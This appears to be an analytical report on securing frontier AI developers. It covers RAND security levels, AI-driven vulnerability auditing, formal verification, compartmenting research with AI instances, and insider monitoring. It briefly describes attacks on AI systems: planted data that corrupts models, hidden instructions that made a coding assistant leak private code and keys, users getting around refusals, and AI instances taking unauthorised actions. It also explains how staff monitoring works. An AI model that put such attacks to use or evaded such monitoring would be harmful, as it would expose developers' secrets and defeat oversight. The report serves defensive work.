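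The experts disagreed sharply about whether the strictest measures were worth the expense, though both sides generally accepted that the measures would be expensive and that the threat was real. Some specialists in conventional cybersecurity also doubted the value of shielded and soundproofed rooms, which most participants with an intelligence background considered essential. Only one of the 20 experts listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group was much better placed to judge attacks than to judge how much research a compartment would prevent.

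### Why weights can stay on a server and insights cannot

A developer can confine weights because hardly anyone needs to read them directly. Staff and customers send a model questions and receive answers, so the company can keep the weights behind an interface that doesn't allow copying. Level 2 of RAND's framework for securing weights already requires developers to store them only on servers, not laptops.

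A physical limit on how fast data can leave the building can delay the theft of a large weights file by months, but it does little to protect insights. Even at 2.5 megabits per second, a 100-page training recipe in plain text takes about one second to copy. A limit low enough to prevent this would also stop nearly all useful work.

Researchers can't improve a method they don't know, so insights also have to exist in their heads. Isolating the network protects the written version, but researchers take what they know home with them. They also discuss their work aloud, and sound is hard to contain. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects, such as a bag of chips, that vibrated slightly as someone spoke nearby. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that completely isolating insights is extremely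 difficult and may be infeasible.

They suggest that a developer might reasonably keep its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. That would suit a company that mainly fears the theft of a finished model. In a long race, however, it would leave the leader's methods poorly protected, and Aschenbrenner argued that methods needed strong protection years before weights did.

### A first standard for level 5

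RAND's reports describe what each level would involve without telling developers to adopt it. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes government specialists and security staff from AI companies, drafted detailed requirements for level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers only the measures that developers must plan years ahead. The group wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding that they need it.

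The draft disconnects the whole research network from the outside world. Within that network, the weights are kept in even more isolated areas called enclaves, each inside a single facility with a physical limit on outgoing data. Only code that has passed testing and carries a digital signature can run in an enclave, so researchers cannot experiment there interactively. Researchers and AI systems doing research can try out new code elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with few privileges. This preserves some of the speed a stricter design would lose.

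The bandwidth limit is a problem for large training runs, which may need chips at several sites to exchange data constantly. Under the draft, staff would have to make any transfer above the limit by carrying encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across several sites infeasible. They suggest that the sites could synchronise once a day by moving drives between them, but call this speculative.

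Sales are another difficulty, because a model on an isolated network can't answer customers over the internet. The draft concerns a developer that is close to automating AI research and would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling it. A leader that still depends on sales would have to keep a copy of the weights on less isolated systems, where the level 5 protections would not fully apply.

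The draft also leaves some problems unsolved. Outside data may contain hidden instructions or examples designed to corrupt a model, and no known method reliably detects those planted by a sophisticated attacker. It is also unclear whether private companies can vet staff well enough. The draft's top tier requires a long disclosure form modelled on the American government's, interviews with the employee and their references, and new checks every 13 months. But a company can use only the records that private employers may lawfully see, a serious weakness against a state that has spent years preparing a recruit.

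### How secure developers are today

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) judged that no AI company yet met level 3, which would mean none could reliably stop criminal groups or insiders. This was an outside assessment, and companies have had more than a year to improve since.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic says it currently aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The roadmap doesn't place the company on RAND's scale, and Anthropic withholds some details to avoid helping attackers. Protection against most attackers is a weak assurance in a race between countries, where the attackers that matter most are a few very capable states.

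Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the industry than it claims to have reached. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates its recommendations for the industry from the company's own roadmap. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the recommendations introduced with version 3 named RAND's level 4 and called for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. He argues that Anthropic should try very hard to meet at least the standard it thinks everyone should have to meet.

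In May 2026 Anthropic said that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments and was running its own workloads in them to find out how much they reduced productivity. It also planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon, but had given the corresponding physical security a lower priority. The October update gives no figure for lost productivity, which would be useful even from a single company because RAND's experts relied only on their judgment.

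An incident in the spring shows how people can get around strong protection of the weights by exploiting a simpler weakness. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at outside data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models they weren't supposed to use. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic doesn't offer to the general public. The contractors took no weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip, after the access had been open for several weeks.

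### What more labour could supply

Some security measures are rare mainly because they need more skilled work than a company can afford. With enough competent people, a developer could review every outside software component, investigate every alert and test the boundaries of every compartment. It could even use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that critical software behaves as intended. AI that does this work well would make these measures much cheaper. It might also shorten Chen's wait by drafting summaries for people inside the compartment to check.

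Other measures depend on things that take years to build or obtain. Level 5 facilities need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and almost no windows. Construction and official approval can each take a long time. Suitable chips also take years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls securing weights against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in the field and proposes that hardware enforce the protection. Chip designers must build such features in before manufacturing starts. Thiergart and colleagues find that today's commercial chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor to keep their memory isolated, and commercial security designs aren't meant to protect against physical attacks.

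More labour can occasionally replace hardware. On current chips, an attacker could combine several permitted operations to smuggle data out. A developer can wait for chips that prevent this, or allow only a small set of operations that it has checked cannot leak data in any combination. The second option takes a lot of work, which makes it well suited to AI.

| Measure | Main limit | What AI labour might change |
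|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code and outside components | skilled labour | far more thorough review |
| Investigating alerts and testing compartments | skilled labour | continuous coverage |
| Passing answers between compartments | time of cleared researchers | shorter waits |
| Shielded, isolated buildings | construction and approval | little beyond faster planning |
| Chips with built-in protection | design and manufacturing cycles | stricter software as a partial substitute |
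| Separate suppliers for each compartment | number of trustworthy suppliers | little |
| Vetting to government standard | legal access to records, and clearance queues | faster reading of records, but no new legal access |
| Travel limits and on-site housing | what staff will accept | fewer people to restrict, if AI does more of the research |

Levels 1 to 3 consist mostly of software, procedures and attention, so capable AI could help a leader reach them quickly. Levels 4 and 5 depend much more on buildings, chips and clearances. A leader that starts on these only once its AI is worth stealing will have to wait for them, however good its AI is. The SL5 Task Force's six-month target applies only to developers that have already done this slow work.

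## Auditing and rebuilding software with AI

AI has a longer public record in finding and fixing software mistakes than in any other security work. A leading developer relies on millions of lines of code to protect its secrets, including operating systems, encryption libraries, network equipment and its own tools. A mistake in any of them may let an outsider read files or take over a server. Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability or flaw, and a zero-day while the software's maintainers don't know about it.

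### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

In an AI audit, a model reads the code and looks for possible flaws. It tries to confirm each one by writing an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. Most systems combine this with fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on enormous numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Once an input triggers a flaw, the model looks for the cause and writes a patch. It then rebuilds the program and checks that the input no longer triggers the flaw and that the program still passes its tests. Someone must then release the new version, and every user must install it.

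Much of the evidence on where these steps fail comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Most of the flaws were newly written so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model access.

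Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37 and 25 percent. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, while *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the contest, counted 25, of which the teams patched 12.

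DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any single success as a task, whether a patch, a demonstration that a flaw exists, or a correct verdict on someone else's report, so $152 is not the average cost of fixing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That overstates the cost of one repair, because several teams often fixed the same flaw. Either figure is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

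Finding the flaws was often easy. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model. The teams' systems found 22 that the fuzzer had missed, mainly because a language model can work out what an input must look like to reach the faulty code. The systems were less reliable at confirming flaws. One planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that ran the program once discarded correct evidence. Four flaws in a PDF program went unpatched because no system triggered them.

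Faulty patches can be hard to notice because some pass every automatic check. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI tools a working example of each flaw and asked for a fix. One tool produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers judged 20 of them wrong. The other produced 57 that passed, and reviewers judged 26 wrong. Some patches stopped the crash but left its cause in place. Others blocked one path to the flaw and missed a second, or changed the program's behavior in ways that its tests didn't cover. Both tools used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. A newer model should make fewer such mistakes, but the same automatic checks would still miss many of them.

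Ordinary breakdowns also decided much of the contest. Two of the three best systems stopped working partway through, and the winner gained most of its margin because it kept running.

Once a patch is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that fixes to the Chrome browser take weeks to reach most users by the normal route, and that some users then put off restarting the browser. Chrome's security team merges serious fixes directly into the current version and is trying out two security releases a week.

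### Large finds and slow repairs

In November 2024, Google introduced Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Big Sleep finds and reproduces each flaw by itself, and that a human expert checks the result before Google reports it. Its best-known find was in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. Techzine reports that years of fuzzing and manual review had missed the flaw. Attackers already knew of it and were about to use it. Google Cloud credits Big Sleep, together with clues from Google's threat-intelligence team, with stopping them.

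Experts have missed many flaws in software they have examined for decades. In January 2026, the maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, announced twelve zero-days. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that a single AI system, built by the company AISLE, found all twelve.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software before attackers had comparable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

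Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself. On 2 November, its public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, many of them unreviewed, and had patched 629 of the flaws. In May, according to The Decoder, they had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 flaws. So the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled to 12 percent, while the number still unpatched tripled to nearly 4,500.

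Critics dispute how good these results are. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed, about a third of Anthropic's figure. It also notes that maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's free scanning service. That service sends out findings without human review, so its error rate isn't comparable with the 94 percent figure. But the firms that produced that figure work for Anthropic, and they count a flaw as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it.

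| Programme | Flaws found | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | all, by design | 43 |
| Anthropic's open-source scanning, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | 629 |
| Glasswing partners and Anthropic together, to October 2026 | not stated | about 135,000 | over 9,300 patches |
| FuzzingBrain, a system from the DARPA final, after the contest | 62 | 43 | 36 |
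| Chrome, versions 149 and 150 | not stated | not stated | 1,072 |

The combined figures for the Glasswing partners come from a survey. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives the partners' share as at least 129,000. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* gives the number of patches and reports that only 33 organisations answered the survey. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, reports the later results of FuzzingBrain.

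FuzzingBrain sent out a few dozen reports, and maintainers fixed more than half of the flaws. Anthropic sent out thousands of reports, often to volunteers, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. Google made 1,072 fixes in two versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. AI drafted fixes for most of the flaws, and Google also had paid engineers who were responsible for the code and could approve a fix.

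An AI developer guarding its own systems is in much the same position as Google. It can patch its own tools and install the new version on its own servers the same day, without waiting for millions of users to restart anything. Anthropic gives this as a main reason its business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7. Code from outside is harder to fix, and Chrome alone relies on more than 2,300 components that other people maintain. A leader could write its own patches for open-source components, but it would then have to maintain its own versions. It has to wait for the supplier to fix flaws in a closed product, such as a firewall.

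If someone steals a leading developer's code, the developer also now has less time to fix the flaws in it. Google's security firm Mandiant used a chain of AI agents to examine code stolen from a company and found more than 100 serious flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. The thief may have tools that are nearly as good. Theft of internal code, like Linwei Ding's, therefore makes another break-in easier as well as leaking knowledge.

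### How thorough the repair must be

Suppose an attacker can find ten flaws in a leader's systems, any one of which would be enough to get in. The leader's audit has fixed each flaw with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it has fixed all ten is q^10, so the chance that at least one is still open is 1 − q^10. That is 65 percent if q is 0.9, 9.6 percent if q is 0.99, and 1 percent if q is 0.999.

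An attacker with better AI might find a hundred flaws instead of ten. The chance that at least one is still open then rises to 63 percent if q is 0.99 and to 9.5 percent if q is 0.999. Each time the attacker finds ten times as many flaws, the defender has to cut the share it misses to roughly a tenth to keep the risk the same.

A company's protection depends on what share of the flaws known to an attacker it has fixed. It could fix thousands of flaws and gain little if the attacker found different ones. Before AI did much of the searching, two parties rarely found the same flaw. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 privately held zero-days and estimated that outsiders would discover about 6 percent of such a stock within a year. That year Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and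 concluded that a second party found 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. If the defender had fixed 20 percent of the flaws known to an attacker (a q of 0.2), an attacker with ten flaws would almost certainly have one that still worked.

Those studies measured how often other people happened to find the same flaw. A defender that searches all its own code should do much better, but the DARPA final suggests that one good search still isn't enough. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) reports that FuzzingBrain, the system from the fourth-placed team, found 28 flaws, of which 22 were planted and six were previously unknown. The seven teams together found 54 planted flaws. If FuzzingBrain had been the defender and the other six systems the attackers, the attackers would have found at least 32 flaws that it had missed. Its q could not have exceeded 0.41, even if it had patched everything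 it found. Technical breakdowns lowered some teams' scores, so the overlap between working systems is probably higher.

Different parties also seem to find the same flaws more often as models improve. For reports sent from January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic says it is making the change because others increasingly find the same flaws, but it has released no figures. The duplicates on its dashboard don't measure this, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings.

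Greater overlap between the flaws that the attacker's and defender's models find helps a defender that patches quickly, since it is more likely to have already fixed whatever the attacker finds. A slow defender is worse off, because the attacker's model may well have found the same flaws, which stay usable until someone installs the fixes.

The assumption that the ten outcomes are independent is also doubtful, because a defender's omissions tend to cluster, for example in a component it never scanned. In the extreme case, the defender has fixed either all ten flaws or none, and with a q of 0.9 the chance that any flaw is open is 10 percent instead of 65. Uneven coverage is more dangerous. If nine of the flaws are in code where q is 0.999 and the tenth is in a supplier's product where it is 0.5, the chance of an open flaw is about 50 percent, and further work on the nine would barely change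 it.

A well-designed system doesn't depend on a single barrier. If the weights sit behind three barriers and each has a 9.6 percent chance of an open flaw, the chance that an attacker can get through all three is less than one in a thousand. This is true only if the barriers fail independently. If they all run on the same operating system, one flaw in it can defeat all three.

### Replacing code instead of repairing it

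A q of 0.999 is hard for any search to reach, because a defender never knows how many flaws it has missed. Rewriting the software in a different programming language can remove some kinds of flaw without anyone having to find them.

Programmers working in C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, have to manage the computer's memory themselves. A small mistake can let an attacker write data beyond the space the program set aside for it, or make the program use memory it has already given up. About two-thirds of the more than 90 flaws that Anthropic found and that are listed in the CVE catalogue, the standard public register of software flaws, are memory errors of this kind. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of them, either by rejecting the faulty code during compilation or by stopping the program before it does harm.

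The obstacle has always been the labour of rewriting working software. Google says that most of Chrome is still in C++ and that it is using Rust first for the parts with the worst history, such as the code that reads images and fonts. It expects AI to speed up projects that would otherwise have taken years or never started. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, was similarly ported from Zig to Rust in 2026. Zig leaves much of the memory management to the programmer.

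A faithful rewrite in Rust copies any mistakes in the original program's logic. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. A Rust version with the same flaw would be equally dangerous. Rust also lets programmers mark sections of code as unsafe, where the compiler doesn't enforce all its rules, and a hurried port from C may contain many such sections.

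### What a proof covers

Formal verification can rule out mistakes in logic as well. It involves proving that the code always satisfies its specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. A simple, well-tested program called a proof checker confirms every step of the proof. RAND's level 5 therefore calls for verified systems software. AI labour suits the task unusually well because the checker rejects a wrong proof no matter who or what wrote it, whereas a set of tests can miss a wrong patch.

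Until recently, the human effort was prohibitive. The standard example is seL4, a kernel (the central part of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do). In 2009, an Australian team completed the main proof for its roughly 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable methods and tools. At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, a system of a million lines would need nearly 1,300 person-years, and probably more, because its parts would interact in more ways.

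Language models have sharply cut the effort for small programs. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a test in which models had to write both a program and its proof for each of more than 12,000 specifications. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically, 44 percent in a verified form of Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof itself. Most of the tasks were short, and models have improved considerably since then.

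In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude write a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The result is useful software, but it is far smaller and simpler than the systems that protect a model's weights.

The zlib theorem also shows how much depends on the specification. A well-known attack on decompression software uses a tiny file that expands until it fills a server's memory, and this doesn't violate the theorem. Someone has to think of every property that matters and state it correctly. AI can suggest properties, but the checker can't detect a missing one. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the remaining risk comes from properties people forgot to specify.

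Proofs also rest on assumptions about everything beneath the code. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked as described and that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, made no mistakes. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler. The hardware assumption is harder to remove. In 2018 researchers showed that programs could infer secrets from the timing of ordinary processors even when the software was correct. A leader that relied on software proven correct would still need chips it could trust.

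A verified system can also leak secrets if it is misconfigured. It enforces whatever rules an administrator gives it, so granting access to the wrong group exposes data even when the code has no flaws. An intruder with a stolen password gets the same access as its owner. A proof about a server also can't stop a researcher who is authorized to read a training recipe from describing it to a friend.

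## Research with fewer human insiders

A leading developer whose software had no flaws would still have to trust everyone who reads its research. The experts RAND consulted ranked spying through people as their top concern, and auditing code does nothing to prevent it. If AI did most of the research, the developer could share each insight with far fewer people.

### Headcount and the chance of a leak

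Suppose that each person who knows an insight has an independent 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, whether by selling it, talking carelessly or taking it to a new employer. The chance that none of n people leaks it that year is 0.995^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^n.

| People who know the insight | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance within five years | Expected leaks per year | Average wait for the first leak |
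|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | almost 100% | 5 | about 10 weeks |
| 100 | 39% | 92% | 0.5 | 2 years |
| 20 | 9.5% | 39% | 0.1 | 10 years |

The RAND team estimates that insights stay valuable for weeks to years. A group of 20 people would probably keep most of them secret until they no longer mattered, while many would get out of a group of 1,000 within months.

The 0.5 percent is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true figure. At 0.1 percent, the yearly chance of a leak would be 63 percent for 1,000 people and 2 percent for 20. A modest cut in a large staff may achieve little. At 0.5 percent, halving a staff of 1,000 lowers the chance only from 99 to 92 percent.

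The formula assumes everyone is equally well informed. If only 50 of the 1,000 know a complete training recipe, the chance that it leaks is 22 percent, and replacing the other 950 with AI would not change that. Access also extends beyond researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that many techniques are useful only if a company shares them widely with engineers and IT staff.

Leaks are probably not independent either, because people in one company often become unhappy at the same time, for example over a change of leadership or a military contract. If each person's chance of leaking is 0.1 percent in nine years out of ten and 4.1 percent in the tenth, the average is still 0.5 percent a year. But with 20 people, the chance of at least one leak is 2 percent in an ordinary year and 57 percent in the bad one.

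The formula also doesn't account for spies choosing whom to approach. Suppose a foreign intelligence service can make 20 serious attempts at recruitment a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success. If the leader has 20 insiders, the service can approach all of them, and the chance that at least one agrees is 33 percent. If the leader has 1,000, the service can still approach only 20, so its chance is no better. It may be worse, because some of those 20 won't know the insight. Cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 20 would therefore prevent many careless leaks but wouldn't reduce the risk of recruitment.

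Even so, a very large cut in the number of insiders would probably help. If extra attention from spies raised the yearly risk for each of 20 people to 2.5 percent, the group would be about as likely to leak as 100 people at 0.5 percent. Each of the 20 would need a yearly risk of about 22 percent for the group to be as likely to leak as 1,000 people at 0.5 percent. The leader could also spend much more on each person's pay and vetting, and would find it easier to persuade 20 people than 1,000 to accept level 5's travel limits and on-site housing.

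### Compartments staffed by AI instances

An instance is one running copy of a model. Thousands of instances can run from the same weights, and each works only from its instructions, the files it is allowed to open and what it has written so far. Running a model doesn't normally change its weights, so the developer can delete an instance's files and working text when a task ends, and the model retains nothing of what that instance read. A human researcher who leaves a compartment may remember its contents for years.

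AI workers that can be deleted after a task would make RAND's rule against working in two top compartments less of a hindrance to research. In the earlier scenario, Dr. Chen could only ask the training team how its recipe depended on her data. A new AI instance could read both the recipe and her data, work out how they interact, and send her a short conclusion before the company deletes it. It might also notice something neither team had thought to ask about. But enough precise conclusions would let Chen reconstruct the recipe, so the company would have to limit how much each answer reveals and how many she receives.

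Splitting work among instances may also take less effort than splitting it among people. A person who joins a project may need weeks to learn it. An instance usually starts a task with no memory of earlier ones, so a developer that uses many instances already has to write down what each needs to know. To compartmentalize the work, the developer would also need to decide which instances receive which notes.

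The size of that saving is unknown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which agents based on its Claude model studied how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23 percent of the performance normally lost through weak supervision. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents designed every experiment. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents shared their findings with one another throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have worked in separate compartments.

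Instances of one model also share its weaknesses. A message that tricks one into revealing a file would probably trick the others, so the leading developer can't treat them as independent insiders. The instances may also take actions that nobody authorised.

### How much research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI works without human involvement.

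Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, but none reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

OpenAI made a similar claim that month. In a post titled *Research acceleration*, it said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

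Both companies were rating themselves. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside view of one of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the increase in pace. It adds that METR heard at the company that research advances mainly through people working with AI rather than AI working alone.

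Estimates of how much AI helps each employee vary far more, and they affect the chance of a leak. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers wanted only to maintain its previous pace. If AI made each person 12 times as productive, as Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls in October, 83 people could do the work. If each had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking per year, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be 34 percent. In March, the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was a fourfold gain. At that level the company would need 250 people, and the chance of a leak would be 71 percent. With a twofold gain, it would need 500 people, and the chance would be 92 percent.

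METR treated the twelvefold estimate as very weak evidence, and Anthropic thought the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. METR's twofold figure doesn't settle the question either, because it measures the company's overall progress, which also depends on chips and data.

### Whether fewer people have access

None of these measures counts the people who know an insight. When Claude leads a task, a person still supervises it and can read the results. The number of people with access falls only if one supervisor replaces several researchers, and a company racing its competitors may prefer to keep all its researchers and move faster. Anthropic's doubled pace is consistent with that choice.

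Total headcount is also a poor guide to how many people have access to a company's most valuable insights. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew rapidly in 2025, but many of the new employees sell or support products and have no reason to see a training recipe. There is no good public evidence that this number has fallen at any company.

Anthropic's own account suggests that each researcher may now know more, since it describes people steering far more work than before and covering a broader range of it, which is the opposite of compartmentalization. But one employee remarked that colleagues used to ask one another for small favours, such as help with running a script, and now ask Claude. With fewer of these conversations, people may learn less about what other teams are doing.

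Dismissing researchers would not bring secrecy immediately. If a leading developer dismissed 900 of its 1,000 researchers, those 900 would still know every method they had used, and many would join competitors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees may not realise that what they know is proprietary.

Cutting research staff would protect only insights discovered afterward, while older ones would stay exposed until they lost their value. A leading developer could get much of the same benefit by keeping its staff and telling fewer of them about new work.

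### Know-how in logs and weights

When researchers no longer hold some of the knowledge, it has to be recorded somewhere for AI to use it. Some of it will be in code and documents, as it is now, and some in logs of what agents did. These logs can be unusually valuable because they include failed experiments. Until now, a trailing developer has learned about a rival's failures mainly by hiring its staff. With a good set of the rival's logs, it could avoid the same mistakes without hiring anyone.

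Deleting an instance protects an insight only if the logs are deleted too, and the developer has good reasons to keep them. Mint reports that Anthropic has a system that checks agents' activity afterward, which requires a record of that activity. The engineers who run such a system might be able to read logs from every compartment, so one engineer could know more than any single researcher did before.

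How a developer gives a research model an insight matters even more. If an instance reads the insight in a document, ordinary access rules can control who sees it. Training the model on internal research may make it better at research, but it also puts the insight into weights that every instance shares. The model may then repeat the insight to any employee who asks, including people outside the compartment. Developers can train a model to refuse, but users often find ways around refusals. Methods for removing information from a model have often left it recoverable.

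An assistant can leak insights even without such training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe coding assistants that can search a company's entire codebase and may suggest a sensitive algorithm to someone who isn't allowed to open the original file. Outsiders can also exploit this broad access. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code and access keys from private projects.

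RAND's level 2 already calls for controls on using insights as training data. A leader could go further and train a separate version of its model for each compartment. No version would learn from all the research, so the leader would lose some of the benefit of training, and it would have more model files to guard.

A single model trained on all of a leader's insights would be a far more valuable target than any employee. Suppose 100 researchers each know 5 percent of those insights and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of leaking all they know. That averages half a leak, or 2.5 percent of the insights, each year. The average loss would be the same if thieves had a 2.5 percent chance each year of taking the model's weights. But the researchers' leaks would reach followers a little at a time, while the theft would give a follower everything at once, along with a system that could continue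 the research.

Weights are still much easier to guard than researchers' memories. If a leader protects its weights at security level 4 or 5, storing insights in them rather than in people's heads would probably reduce preventable leaks. But a leader below level 3 would be collecting its best methods in a file that a capable state could probably steal. One outside assessment placed every AI company below level 3 in July 2025.

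### Fewer people who could report wrongdoing

A small, closed staff also makes it easier for a leader to hide misconduct. Suppose each person who sees serious wrongdoing has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. At least one report is almost certain if 100 people see it, but the chance falls to 64 percent with 20 people and 23 percent with five. A leader could instruct its AI agents to report violations, but it could change those instructions if it wanted to abuse its power.

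Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection at level 2. Such protection can make each insider more likely to report wrongdoing without making them more likely to leak to a competitor, but it can't help if no insider sees the wrongdoing.

Outside evaluators could replace some of these witnesses, though the developer may restrict what they can publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they can't see.

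Evaluators who see enough to judge a developer's conduct also become insiders. If 20 of them joined a research staff of 20, and each person had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one leak would rise from 9.5 to 18 percent.

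## Automated monitoring of networks and staff

Even a leading developer with only 20 insiders would want to know if one of them began copying files. Large companies already monitor their networks and staff for signs of theft, and much of the work is deciding which of thousands of alerts matter. Language models could do a good part of that work.

### From an activity log to a blocked transfer

Automated monitoring starts with logs of who signs in, which files each person opens, what data leaves the network and, at some companies, what employees write to one another. Software uses these logs to learn what is normal for each person, such as their working hours and how much they usually upload. It then scores new activity by its distance from this baseline, and a high score triggers an alert. An investigator looks for an innocent explanation, such as a move to a new project. Finally, a person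 or an automatic rule closes the alert, pauses the transfer or locks the account.

Companies automated the early steps of monitoring long before language models. User and entity behaviour analytics, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at level 3, learns what normal activity looks like and scores departures from it. Data-loss-prevention software, also at level 3, checks outgoing files for protected content. People usually still investigate the alerts from both. A language model can read the documents and messages behind an alert, decide what else to look up, and write down its reasons for closing or escalating it.

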